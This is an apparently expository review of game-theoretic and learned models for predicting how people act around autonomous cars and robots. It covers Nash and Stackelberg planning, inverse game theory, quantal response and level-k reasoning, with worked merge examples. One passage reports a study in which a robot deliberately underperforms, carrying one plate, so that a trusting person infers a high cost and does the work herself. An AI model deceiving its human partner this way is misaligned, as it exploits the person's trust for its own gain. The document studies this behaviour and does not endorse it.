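# Modelling people who interact with machines: assuming equilibrium or learning from observed behaviour

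## The problem of predicting someone who is responding to you

A machine that acts alongside people, such as a self-driving car in traffic or a robot arm handing someone a mug, has to predict what the person will do next in order to choose its own actions. This is hard because the person is also watching the machine and acting on their own prediction of what it will do. Researchers have taken two broad approaches. One is to specify what each side wants, model the encounter as a mathematical game, and assume that both sides play an equilibrium, which is a pair of behaviours that neither side would gain by changing alone. The other is to learn from records of such encounters either what people want or simply how they tend to act. The two approaches can lead the same machine to opposite actions in the same situation, for example when a car merges onto a busy road.

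### Why a person is not scenery

Older robotics methods did not model the interaction. A car's software predicted where the other vehicles would be over the next few seconds and planned a path that kept clear of them. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes the result as physically safe but defensive. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives the typical failures as cars that never get to merge on a highway or that get stuck at four-way stops. The merging car does not yet have the gap it needs. If it began to edge into the lane, the driver behind would slow down and open one, but a planner that treats that driver's path as fixed cannot represent this.

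Robots that move among pedestrians have the same trouble, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The robot forecasts a range of possible paths for everyone nearby. Together these paths cover the whole floor, so the robot finds no way through and stops. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) cites several researchers who argue that a robot can freeze even when it has every pedestrian's exact trajectory, if its planner has no model of cooperation. People in a dense crowd leave no robot-sized gap in advance, but they make room for someone who is walking towards them. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) traces the point to work by Trautman and Krause in 2010, and adds a second symptom, the "reciprocal dance", which also happens when two people meet in a corridor and step aside in the same direction.

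Von Neumann and Morgenstern drew the underlying distinction in 1944, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by comparing Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, with a person who has to trade with others. Crusoe faces an ordinary maximisation problem, though it may be a long one. He controls every variable that matters except things like the weather, which follow fixed statistical laws, so he can assign them probabilities. The trader also tries to get the best result, but he controls only some of the variables that decide it. Other people control the rest, and they choose partly by anticipating what he will do.

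Von Neumann and Morgenstern concluded from this that nobody in the trader's position can handle those "alien" variables by statistical assumptions, because the other people act on rational principles too. They argued that a correct method has to work out what those principles are and how they interact. Training a model on ten thousand recorded merges is more or less what they ruled out. Much of the disagreement between the two approaches is about how far von Neumann and Morgenstern were right.

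In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) restrict the problem to cases of interdependence, in which the person's and the machine's actions each affect how well the other does. They add that the person must be willing to change course in response to the machine. A driver who has fallen asleep cannot respond, so a statistical forecast is enough.

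### The terms

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns every outcome a number, which is higher the more the player wants that outcome. Machine-learning researchers call this number a reward, and control engineers often flip its sign and call it a cost. When outcomes depend on chance, a player compares actions by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

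A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. In a game where each player chooses once, at the same time, a policy is either a single action (a pure strategy) or a set of probabilities for the possible actions (a mixed strategy). A best response is the action or policy with the highest expected utility, given what the other side does.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others. For two players with utilities u₁ and u₂, the pair (π₁*, π₂*) is a Nash equilibrium if

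u₁(π₁*, π₂*) ≥ u₁(π₁, π₂*) for every alternative π₁, and
u₂(π₁*, π₂*) ≥ u₂(π₁*, π₂) for every alternative π₂.

The definition is silent on how the players arrive at such a pair, and on which pair to expect when there are several.

In a Stackelberg game the players move in order. A leader commits to an action, and a follower sees it and best-responds. To find the Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader goes through its own actions one at a time, works out the follower's best response to each, and picks the action that leaves the leader best off once the follower has responded. Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, program one-tenth-scale cars this way. With J for cost, L for the leader and F for the follower, their rule is

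a_L* = the a_L that minimises J_L(a_L, BR(a_L)), where BR(a_L) is the a_F that minimises J_F(a_L, a_F).

In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, game theorists assume that a follower with several equally good responses will choose the one that is best for the leader.

Games also differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a cooperative game, as researchers on human–robot interaction use the term, all players share one utility function. Games in between are general-sum. Driving is an example, because two drivers both want to avoid a crash but each would like to go first.

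A robot needs to predict what a person will do even when the two share a goal. Dragan reports an online experiment in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles jointly with a robot avatar, both trying to finish as fast as possible. One version of the robot computed the best joint plan at the start and carried out its own part regardless of what the person did. Another recomputed the plan each time the person reached a target. The second version finished significantly faster and people preferred it, because people departed from the optimal plan even though they shared the robot's goal.

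### A merge, worked through

A machine-driven car on a slip road has to join a lane where a human is driving. If both continue as they are, they will reach the same spot at the same time. Each can Go or Yield. Each cell of the payoff table gives the machine's payoff first and the driver's second.

| | Driver Goes | Driver Yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine Goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **Machine Yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

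If the cars collide, each side loses 10. Passing first is worth 3, passing second is worth 1, and if both brake, neither passes and both receive 0. The numbers are illustrative, but two-by-two games of this kind are common in the research literature. The table resembles the game of chicken, except that a car here would rather yield alone and pass second than have both cars yield, while a player in chicken prefers that both yield. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a table of the same form, with Yield or Merge for the automated vehicle and Yield or Accelerate for the other car. To keep the table this small, it assumes that the automated vehicle interacts only with its neighbours in the queue. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes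 a version in which one automated car and one human driver choose between go and yield at every time step until one of them has passed.

In the table, if the driver Goes, the machine gets −10 for Going and 1 for Yielding, so its best response is to Yield. If the driver Yields, the machine gets 3 for Going and 0 for Yielding, so its best response is to Go. The payoffs are symmetric, so the same holds for the driver. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, one where the machine Goes and the driver Yields, and one where the driver Goes and the machine Yields. In either one, the side that Goes would drop from 3 to 0 if it alone switched, and the side that Yields would drop from 1 to −10.

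There is a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Suppose the driver Goes with probability q. Then Going is worth 3(1 − q) − 10q = 3 − 13q to the machine, and Yielding is worth q. The two are equal when 14q = 3, so q = 3/14, or about 21%. By symmetry, the driver is indifferent when the machine also Goes with probability 3/14. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy, so this is an equilibrium. The outcome is still bad, because each side earns 3/14 on average, about 0.21, which is less than the side that waits earns in either pure equilibrium. Both cars brake in about 62% of encounters and collide in nearly 5%.

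A designer who assumes Nash play has three forecasts to choose from: the driver always Yields, never Yields, or Yields 11 times in 14. Dragan gives this as one of her reasons for not modelling people as solving the full game, since even someone who had computed every equilibrium would not know which one the person was using. Kataria and colleagues found a related problem in a simulation where machines controlled both cars. Two identical cars approached an intersection from rest, each with a Nash-based controller that looked 1.5 seconds ahead. Both chose to yield, which avoided a collision but left the right of way unsettled. Giving one car a higher initial speed was enough to settle which went first.

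The ambiguity disappears if the machine visibly moves first and the driver responds. If the machine Goes, the driver compares −10 with 1 and Yields, and the machine earns 3. If the machine Yields, the driver compares 3 with 0 and Goes, and the machine earns only 1, so the machine should move first and Go. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) applies this principle to cars, with a person who responds to whatever the car does. Without any hand-written signalling rules, the optimisation produced some surprisingly human manoeuvres, such as backing up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. The paper's user study suggested that such moves did change people's behaviour.

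The catch is in who leads. Kataria and colleagues set the roles with a switch in the software, and with consistent roles and equal starts the leader went and the follower yielded. A human driver has no switch. In the table above, two parties who each take themselves for the leader both Go, and each loses 10. (When Kataria and colleagues simulated two leaders, one of the cars gave way anyhow, so the penalty for a wrong assumption depends on the details of the costs and the motion.)

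### From wishes to actions, and back

The reasoning so far has addressed the forward task of predicting behaviour from known payoffs. The inverse task is to infer what people want from what they have been observed to do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, describe the two as the usual task of game theory and its inverse, and Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, pose the inverse problem for leaders and followers. Economists began working on the inverse problem early, and *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) points to a large body of econometric work on it, which has recently focused on using bids in online auctions to infer how much bidders value the goods.

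Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, give a compact formal version for games the size of the merge. They write each player's utility as a weighted sum of known features of the joint action,

u_i(a) = φ_i(a) · w_i,

where φ_i(a) might list the risk and the discomfort of outcome a for player i, and w_i holds the weights that the player puts on them. In the forward task the analyst has the weights and looks for an equilibrium. In the inverse task the analyst has a list of observed joint actions and looks for weights under which those actions are consistent with an equilibrium. The second task therefore needs an assumption from the first. An action is evidence of a wish only given some view of how people get from wishes to actions, and different views will extract different wishes from the same list.

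Inferring people's payoffs has uses beyond prediction. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, name counterfactual analysis and mechanism design. For example, records of merges on an unmarked slip road do not directly show what drivers would do after the highway authority put up a give-way sign. The drivers' payoffs might, if they stay the same when the sign goes up. But inferences about payoffs are fragile. Feik and colleagues warn that one established family of methods is highly sensitive to noisy or inconsistent observations. Zhang and colleagues point out that the behaviour of typical learning agents depends only on differences in utility between a player's own actions. If we added 5 to both of the driver's payoffs in the row where the machine Goes, the driver would still prefer Yielding by 11 points, so no record of choices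 in this game would reveal the change.

### When the records disagree with the equilibrium

Suppose now that someone does have records, and that they show drivers yielding to a car that Goes only 70% of the time. The machine can put that frequency straight into its own payoffs. Going is worth

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−10) = −0.9.

Yielding is worth 1 if the driver then goes. The Stackelberg plan is worth −0.9 instead of the predicted 3, so the machine should yield, even if drivers sometimes hesitate after it does. Yielding is then worth between 0 and 1, which is still more than −0.9.

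More generally, if drivers yield with probability p, the expected value of Going is 3p − 10(1 − p) = 13p − 10. That exceeds 1 only when p is greater than 11/13, or about 85%. A forecast that the driver will yield can be right four times out of five and still be a bad basis for Going, because the loss is so large when it is wrong. A value of −10 also understates how bad a collision is. At −100, drivers would have to yield more than 98% of the time to justify Going.

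This calculation uses a frequency and does not require the driver's payoffs. A designer who trusts that frequency, and expects it to hold for the next merge, does not need to know why drivers behave as they do.

A best-responding driver who has the payoffs in the table and sees that the machine has committed itself will yield every time, so a yielding rate of 70% means that some assumption in the model is false. It could be the assumption that people play an equilibrium. Dragan doubts that solving the game would be a good model of how people decide in everyday tasks, even if the computation were easy and the equilibrium unique. But people could also be playing an equilibrium of a different game from the one the designer wrote down, and we cannot tell which explanation is right from a single percentage.

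It is also unclear what we can infer about drivers' wishes from the 70%. Every driver may want what the table lists but choose imperfectly, as in models of quantal response, where better actions are more likely but not certain. Three drivers in ten may not have seen the car. Those three may instead have expected an automated car to brake for them, in which case they want the same things as everyone else but have different beliefs. Or they may care more about getting ahead.

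In the mixed Nash equilibrium, the driver's probability of Going is whatever makes the machine indifferent between its options, so it depends on the machine's payoffs. A driver who Goes 30% of the time would fit a game in which the machine loses 6 instead of 10 in a collision, and we could not infer from that figure how much the driver minds a collision.

Drivers also may not keep yielding 70% of the time once the machine acts on that figure. They yielded at that rate to cars that behaved in a certain way, and a machine that now waits at every merge behaves differently. Drivers may learn to count on it to wait. If the machine always Goes instead, they might learn to give way, or to speed up and close the gap. Sagheb and colleagues had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each interact 36 times with a car that planned as a Stackelberg leader. By the end, people gave way to it less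 than at the start.

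## The case for assuming equilibrium

The main argument for equilibrium models is that people may change their behaviour when the machine changes. For example, drivers who gave way 70% of the time to one kind of car may behave differently towards another. Supporters of these models include structural econometricians, who estimate the preferences behind market data to predict the effects of untried policies, and roboticists who plan a machine's movements by solving games. Both groups expect people's preferences to stay the same when their behaviour changes, so an analyst who knows those preferences can work out the new equilibrium without waiting for new data.

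### Predicting behaviour under new rules

Auctions are a standard example. In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Someone who bids the item's full value gains nothing by winning, so people bid less. Suppose there are two bidders, and each privately values the item at some amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. In equilibrium each bids half their value, so an econometrician who sees a bid of 30 infers a value of 60.

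Now the seller switches to a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder still wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Each bidder then does best by bidding their true value, whatever the others do, so the econometrician predicts a bid of 60. A model trained to reproduce past bids would still predict 30. If two more such bidders instead join the original first-price auction, the equilibrium bid rises to three quarters of a bidder's value, so the econometrician predicts 45.

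Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the argument on simulated first-price auctions with four bidders. They inferred from the bids how much each bidder valued the item, then lowered the average valuations of three of the bidders and let everyone settle into a new equilibrium. The fourth bidder earned an average of 0.464 with its true valuation, 0.458 with the inferred valuation and 0.386 with its old bidding rule.

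These bidders were programs that had already converged on an equilibrium, so the experiment shows how well the method works when its main assumption is true. The result also depended on the form of the utility function. When Fu and colleagues replaced the single valuation with a neural network that could represent many kinds of utility, the bidder earned 0.366, no better than copying. The network had learned a utility function that fitted the old auction but not the new one. In the successful version, the rule that a winner's payoff is value minus price was built in.

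### Solving for both sides at once

Roboticists also use equilibrium because the driver and the car each act on a prediction of the other, which *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) calls an infinite regress. In an equilibrium, each side is already responding as well as it can to what the other will actually do, so neither has a reason to change its action and the regress ends.

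Peters (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, compares game-theoretic planning with two simpler designs. One is the older method of planning around fixed forecasts. The other chooses all the agents' movements together to minimise a single total cost. This second design captures the robot's influence on the others, but it treats all the agents as sharing one goal, so it cannot represent a driver who blocks a gap because he wants it for himself. Peters's planners solve a game over the next several seconds and take both the robot's plan and its forecast of the other agents from the same equilibrium. The robot carries out the first part of the plan, then solves a new game from wherever everyone has ended up.

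The approach also needs relatively little data. If we assume that a driver is minimising a weighted combination of delay, discomfort and closeness to other cars, we have only a few weights to estimate. Peters notes that methods with such built-in structure can often learn from a small sample. Generative models that imitate behaviour without assuming any goal can represent a wider range of it, but they need much more data, and he considers the amount prohibitive when several agents interact. He also rejects having the robot learn its own strategy by copying demonstrations, because nobody can demonstrate in advance every situation in which it will have to act safely.

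### Planning as the leader

A Stackelberg planner solves one optimisation problem inside another. Let x be the current positions and speeds, u_R the machine's planned sequence of steering and acceleration commands, and u_H the person's. With R for reward, the planner looks for

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)),
where u_H*(x, u_R) is the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H).

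The second line is the person's problem and the first is the machine's. This is the same rule as in the two-action merge, where the machine could simply check both of its actions. Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so here the planner starts from some plan and improves it in small steps, using the slope

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (du_H*/du_R).

The first term is the direct effect of changing the plan. The second is the effect of the person's response to that change, which a planner leaves out if it treats the person's path as fixed.

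A small example shows what the second term does. Suppose a car chooses how far to edge towards a lane, e, and the driver behind chooses how hard to brake, b. The driver dislikes braking and any mismatch between her braking and the car's position, so R_H = −b² − (e − b)². The car's reward increases when she brakes and decreases as it edges out, which is risky, so R_R = 4b − e². Her best response to any e is b = e/2. Substituting this into the car's reward gives 2e − e², which is highest at e = 1. The car therefore edges out by 1, she brakes by 0.5, and the car's reward is 1.

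Sadigh and colleagues built their 2016 driving planner on this principle, and several later planners follow it. They learned the driver's reward, R_H, from recorded driving instead of writing it by hand. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from their actions. Since nobody drives perfectly, they assumed that drivers are noisily optimal, with the probability of a manoeuvre proportional to exp(R_H). So the planner was partly learned from data, even though it used the learned reward in a game.

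The resulting car merged in front of people to make them slow down, and blocked two lanes so that a driver would move to a third. The designers had asked for some of these effects. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) points out that when the aim was to slow the human driver down, the car's reward included a penalty on the square of her speed. The same paper notes that, to make the problem solvable, the designers assumed that the car plans first and that the driver knows its whole plan and treats it as fixed. A real driver sees only the beginning of a manoeuvre and has to guess the rest.

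Researchers disagree about whether to call this a game, though the mathematics is the same either way. Dragan describes the person as responding rationally to what the robot does, not as playing a game. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the same work as an approximate solution of a Stackelberg game.

### Planning without a leader

A Nash planner would keep the car in its own lane in the braking example. It looks for a pair of values where e is best for the car given b, and b is best for the driver given e. If b is fixed, edging out only adds risk, so the car chooses e = 0 and the driver has no reason to brake. The car earns 0 instead of 1, and the driver loses nothing instead of 0.5. The choice of solution concept therefore affects both what the machine predicts about other people and how much it imposes on them.

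The difference shrinks when the game lasts for several steps. In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each player's policy depends on the current state, so a player can account for how its move now will change what the other does later. Such an equilibrium is hard to compute exactly for moving vehicles, so *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2026) approximates it. The method starts from a guess at both players' paths. Near those paths, it replaces the equations of motion with linear ones and the costs with quadratic ones, which gives a game that standard equations can solve. The solution gives new policies and paths, and the method repeats the process until the paths stop changing. The result is a local equilibrium, so the method could miss another equilibrium with very different paths.

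### Inferring utilities from recorded play

Both kinds of planner need the person's utility function, and inverse game theory, the inverse task described earlier, can supply it. If the record shows that the machine Went and the driver Yielded, the driver's utility has to satisfy

u_D(machine Goes, driver Yields) ≥ u_D(machine Goes, driver Goes).

A matching inequality holds for the machine. When each utility is a weighted sum of known features, the inequalities are linear in the weights, and a computer can solve large numbers of them.

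Too many utility functions satisfy the inequalities. One that makes a driver indifferent to everything satisfies them all, because every action is then optimal. Fu and colleagues rule this out with a stronger condition, which also requires someone who maximises the inferred utility to do about as well as the recorded player under every utility function the analyst is considering. A utility function that makes the driver indifferent to crashing fails this condition, because some of those functions penalise crashes.

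Fu and colleagues avoid solving for equilibria by taking one player at a time, holding the others to their recorded behaviour, and running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In a simulated chase game, where one agent tried to reach a target and another tried to keep it away, the policies trained on the inferred rewards were close to an equilibrium. Neither player could have gained more than about 0.07 by changing only its own policy, compared with about 41 for random play. But simply copying the recorded behaviour did slightly better, at about 0.03. The opponents in that game had not changed, so the inferred rewards could add little.

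The shortcut also shows how little one equilibrium can reveal. Fu and colleagues gave it a record of chicken in which one driver always swerved and the other always went straight. It inferred that the first driver simply likes swerving and the second simply likes going straight, whatever the other does. Those payoffs explain the record perfectly but are useless for predicting what happens if the second driver starts to swerve. (How far better data can fix this is a question about recovering true preferences in general.)

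Records of movement add a further difficulty, because sensors are noisy and sometimes miss things. An inverse dynamic game infers costs from paths that unfold over time. Peters treats this as a problem of maximum likelihood, which means choosing the explanation that makes the observations most probable. With y for the observations and θ for the unknown parts of the players' costs, the computer looks for

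the θ, x and u that maximise p(y | x, u),
where x and u satisfy the equilibrium conditions of the game with costs θ.

The conditions require that no player can lower its cost by slightly changing its own actions. Since the computer estimates the true positions and the costs together, it can fill a gap in one car's recording partly from how the other car reacted to it. The same solution also forecasts what everyone will do next. In a second version, Peters works out how the equilibrium would shift if θ changed slightly, and uses this to correct the estimate each time a new observation arrives. He tested that version in simulated traffic and on mobile robots moving around pedestrians.

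### What the person has to know

All of these methods require a utility function of the right form and a person who knows what game she is in. Nash planners also require both sides to play the same equilibrium, and Stackelberg planners require the person to act as the follower. The computer must also finish its calculations before the cars meet.

The form of the utility function is the least well defended assumption. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) assumes that the car has access to the driver's cost. Other designers learn the weights from data, but they still choose which features the weights apply to. The data can also be narrow. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) learned its driver's reward from one person driving among automated cars that followed precomputed routes and so did not react to the driver.

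Equilibrium theorists can say more about common knowledge, the assumption that each side knows the other's utilities, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. If the machine is uncertain but the person is not, the machine can keep several hypotheses about the person. Peters's contingency games produce a branching plan, with one continuation for each hypothesis and an estimate of when the machine will know which one is true. The machine can therefore be less cautious than one that expects to stay uncertain throughout.

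If the person does not know the machine's goal, theorists can use a Bayesian equilibrium. The person holds a belief b over the machine's possible goals θ, and chooses

u_H* = the u_H that maximises the average of R_H(x, u_R*(θ), u_H) over θ drawn from b.

After each of the machine's actions, the person multiplies the probability of each goal θ by the probability that a machine with that goal would act that way, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The machine accounts for this updating when it plans.

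*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a person and a robot setting a table over two rounds. In each round, either can carry up to two plates, but they cannot both carry. At the end, each receives a reward of 1 for every plate on the table. Carrying u plates in a round costs the robot 0.2u² and the person 0.25u². If the person knows the robot's cost, the robot carries two plates in each round, so it earns 2.4 and the person earns 4.

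Now suppose the person thinks the robot's cost coefficient θ could be anything from 0 to 1.5. The robot does better to bring a single plate. In any one round, two plates are worth more to the robot than one if 2 − 4θ > 1 − θ, that is, when θ is below 1/3. A trusting person who sees only one plate concludes that the robot finds plates costly, and carries the next two herself. The robot earns 2.8 and the person 2, and the table has three plates instead of four.

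In the Bayesian equilibrium, the person knows that the robot might be holding back, but under that wide range of possible costs she still ends up carrying the plates. If she starts out fairly sure that the robot's cost is low, the bluff fails and the robot brings two plates each time, whereas a trusting person is still fooled. Under this reply, the person no longer has to know the robot's goal, but she still has to know the probability distribution it came from.

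In a real merge, neither side knows the other's objectives, and both estimate them as they go. Soltanian and Zhang show how this estimation can go wrong when each side treats the other as fully informed. Suppose two pushy drivers approach a junction, each thinking the other is cautious. The first driver keeps going because it expects the second to stop. If the second assumes that the first knows it is facing a pushy driver, it will mistake the first's misjudgement for recklessness.

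Their algorithm, N-PACE, corrects for this. Car i has its own cost parameter θ_i and an estimate of car j's, which it adjusts after each step by

new estimate of θ_j = old estimate − α × (predicted action of j − observed action of j) × (slope of the prediction in θ_j),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The usual method computes the prediction as if j knew the true θ_i. N-PACE replaces θ_i with a running estimate of what j currently believes it to be, which i updates from its own actions in the way that j would.

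In 300 simulated crossings with random levels of aggressiveness, cars that treated each other as fully informed collided 13 times, while cars using N-PACE collided 4 times. Soltanian and Zhang then gave each car an incentive to make its intentions easy to read. With a strong enough incentive, there were no collisions and the cars crossed faster, though they accelerated and braked harder. Programs drove both cars in these tests, and each program knew the other's learning rule. In a separate merging test, the method tolerated errors of up to 70% in each car's guess about the other's starting estimate, but began to diverge with larger errors. Soltanian and Zhang leave open how a machine would discover the way a human driver learns.

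### Which equilibrium, and who leads

When a game has several equilibria, the machine can try to infer which one the person is playing. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) does this for a robot arm that shares a work surface with a person, each moving their own object. The robot samples possible movements for each side, including staying still, and simulates every pair. A pair is worse for a side the longer that side takes to finish, and a collision counts as infinite time for both. The robot keeps the pairs that are Nash equilibria and discards any that are worse for both sides than another equilibrium.

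It then gives each remaining equilibrium a probability based on two factors. One represents a social norm that whoever can finish soonest should go first, and is proportional to exp(−λ × the lower of the two costs). The other measures how well the equilibrium fits what this person has done so far. Suppose the costs are 4 for the robot and 7 for the person if the robot goes first, and 6 and 5 if the person does. With λ = 1, the norm alone implies a 73% probability that the robot should go first. If the person's movements so far favour the person-first equilibrium by nine to one, the combined probability falls to 23%, and the robot waits.

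With simulated partners who were defensive, selfish or norm-following, this robot had fewer than half as many collisions as the best alternative and finished sooner. In a study with human participants, it performed about as well as pairs of people. However, the designers supplied the norm, and a different task would need a different one.

There is a similar reply to the objection against assuming that the machine leads. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* assumes that the driver only responds and never tries to influence the car. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) have the car infer the driver's role from her behaviour. The car solves two Stackelberg games, one with the driver as follower and one with her as leader. In each, the probability that she chooses a manoeuvre is proportional to exp(βR_H), where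 β measures how closely she follows the model, and at β = 0 every manoeuvre is equally likely.

In the earlier merge table, suppose the car and the driver both Go. With β = 1, a follower would Go about twice in 100,000 encounters, while a leader, who expects the car to give way, would Go 88% of the time. A driver with β = 0, whom neither game describes, would Go half the time. If the car started with equal probabilities for these three types, it now assigns 64% to the leader and 36% to the driver with β = 0. If the driver then Yields while the car is still Going, the probability that she has β = 0 rises to about 70%.

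Tian and colleagues use this belief in a safety monitor, which takes over from the planner when a collision is about to become unavoidable. Such monitors usually guard against everything the other driver could physically do, so they intervene too often. This one guards only against actions that are reasonably likely under the game, and as β falls it goes back to guarding against everything. On recorded human traffic, it was less conservative than a conventional monitor. The equilibrium model can be wrong about some drivers as long as the car detects this in time.

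### Computing it in time

Each of these replies adds computation, and the basic problem already requires a lot. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* reports that nested planning takes about four times as long as planning against its simplest fixed prediction of the driver, and proposes switching between models so that the car uses the slower one only some of the time. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) notes that the computation needed to solve the full game grows exponentially with the number of variables describing both cars. It therefore solves the game with a simplified model of how cars move and leaves the details to a separate planner. It argues that human drivers do much the same, since they think a few seconds ahead without working out the exact physics.

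Peters's method does much of the computation before the drive by training a neural network to propose a few good paths for each agent. The robot then only has to solve a small game over those paths. This helps most with two agents. If each agent has 20 candidate paths, there are 400 combinations to evaluate with two agents and 3.2 million with five. Soltanian and Zhang say that extending their method to large groups is still computationally demanding.

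## Keeping the game but relaxing perfect rationality

Behavioural game theorists keep the players, actions and payoffs of a game but drop the assumption that people play perfectly. In their models people still pursue utilities, but they make errors, think only a few steps ahead or rely on a handful of past experiences. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory games played for money, where the researcher sets the payoffs.

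Nash equilibrium assumes that each player best-responds to what they believe the others will do, and that those beliefs are correct. Each behavioural model changes one or both of these assumptions.

| Model | How a player chooses | What the player believes about others |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Takes the best action | The truth |
| Quantal response equilibrium | Takes better actions more often | The truth, including how often others err |
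| Level-k | Takes the best action | Everyone else reasons exactly one step less |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Takes the best action | Everyone else reasons fewer steps, some fewer than others |
| Quantal level-k | Takes better actions more often | Everyone else reasons fewer steps |
| Action-sampling equilibrium | Takes the best action | Others will act as they did in a small sample |
| Payoff-sampling equilibrium | Takes the action that paid more in a small sample | Nothing; only past payoffs matter |
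| Impulse-balance equilibrium | Drifts towards the action that would have paid more | Nothing; only hindsight matters |

### Errors that depend on their cost

When psychologists asked people which of two lights was brighter, people seldom erred if the difference was large and erred almost half the time if it was tiny. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, trace quantal response back to experiments of this kind. The same pattern in a game would mean that people often make cheap mistakes and rarely make expensive ones. In the usual version, called logit, a player takes action a with probability

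P(a) = exp(λ × u(a)) / [the sum of exp(λ × u(b)) over every available action b].

Here u(a) is the expected utility of a, and λ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in utility. Sadigh and colleagues' noisily optimal drivers follow this rule with λ = 1, and β plays the same role as λ in Tian and colleagues' safety monitor.

A driver who can see that the machine is Going gets 1 from Yielding and −10 from Going, so she Yields with probability 1/(1 + exp(−11λ)).

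| λ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver Yields | 50% | 63% | 75% | 90% | 99.6% | 99.998% |

At λ = 0 the driver ignores the payoffs and chooses at random, and as λ rises she approaches a best response. A λ of about 0.077 reproduces the 70% yielding rate that caused problems for the Stackelberg planner. The machine should Go only if drivers Yield more than 11 times in 13, which requires a λ above about 0.155.

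This driver reacts to an action she has seen. When both sides choose at once, each has to allow for the other's errors as well. McKelvey and Palfrey defined the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) for this case in 1995. It is a set of probabilities that satisfies

p_i(a) = exp(λ × u_i(a, p_−i)) / [the sum of exp(λ × u_i(b, p_−i)) over b]

for every player i and action a at the same time, where p_−i stands for the other players' actual probabilities. Players make mistakes, but they have correct beliefs about how often everyone makes them.

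If both sides of the merge Go with the same probability p, the condition becomes p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(3 − 14p))). This gives p = 50% at λ = 0, 32% at λ = 0.5 and 28% at λ = 1, and p approaches the mixed Nash equilibrium of 3/14 as λ grows. But λ = 0.5 also has an equilibrium in which one side Goes 80% of the time and the other less than 2%, so QRE does not determine who goes first. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, follow the usual convention of taking the solution that connects continuously to random play at λ = 0.

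Because players respond to one another's errors, a little noise can change the equilibrium greatly. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each name an amount of money. Both receive the lower amount, but the person who named it also gets a bonus and the other loses the same sum. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so the Nash equilibrium is the lowest amount allowed. Goeree and colleagues point out that for some payoffs, almost all play in the logit QRE is at the high end of the range.

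The model extends to behaviour over time. *EvoQRE* (2026), which models drivers in traffic simulations, replaces u(a) with the total reward a driver can expect after taking action a in the current situation.

### Limited steps of reasoning

A level-k model still assumes that players best-respond, but changes what they believe about how others will play. A level-0 player follows a naive rule, usually choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

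Suppose a level-0 car Goes half the time. A level-1 driver expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 from Yielding and 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 3 = −3.5 from Going, so she Yields. A level-2 driver expects the other car to be level-1 and Yield. She would get 3 from Going and 0 from Yielding, so she Goes. A level-3 driver expects the other car to Go, so she Yields, and higher levels continue to alternate. Two level-2 drivers will crash because each expects the other to Yield.

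These predictions depend heavily on how level 0 is assumed to behave. If a level-0 car Goes only 10% of the time, a level-1 driver expects 1.7 from Going and 0.1 from Yielding, so she Goes, and the prediction for every higher level flips too. Wright and Leyton-Brown return to this problem in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016). They note growing evidence that a substantial fraction of people act without reasoning about others, and that such behaviour can still be fairly sophisticated.

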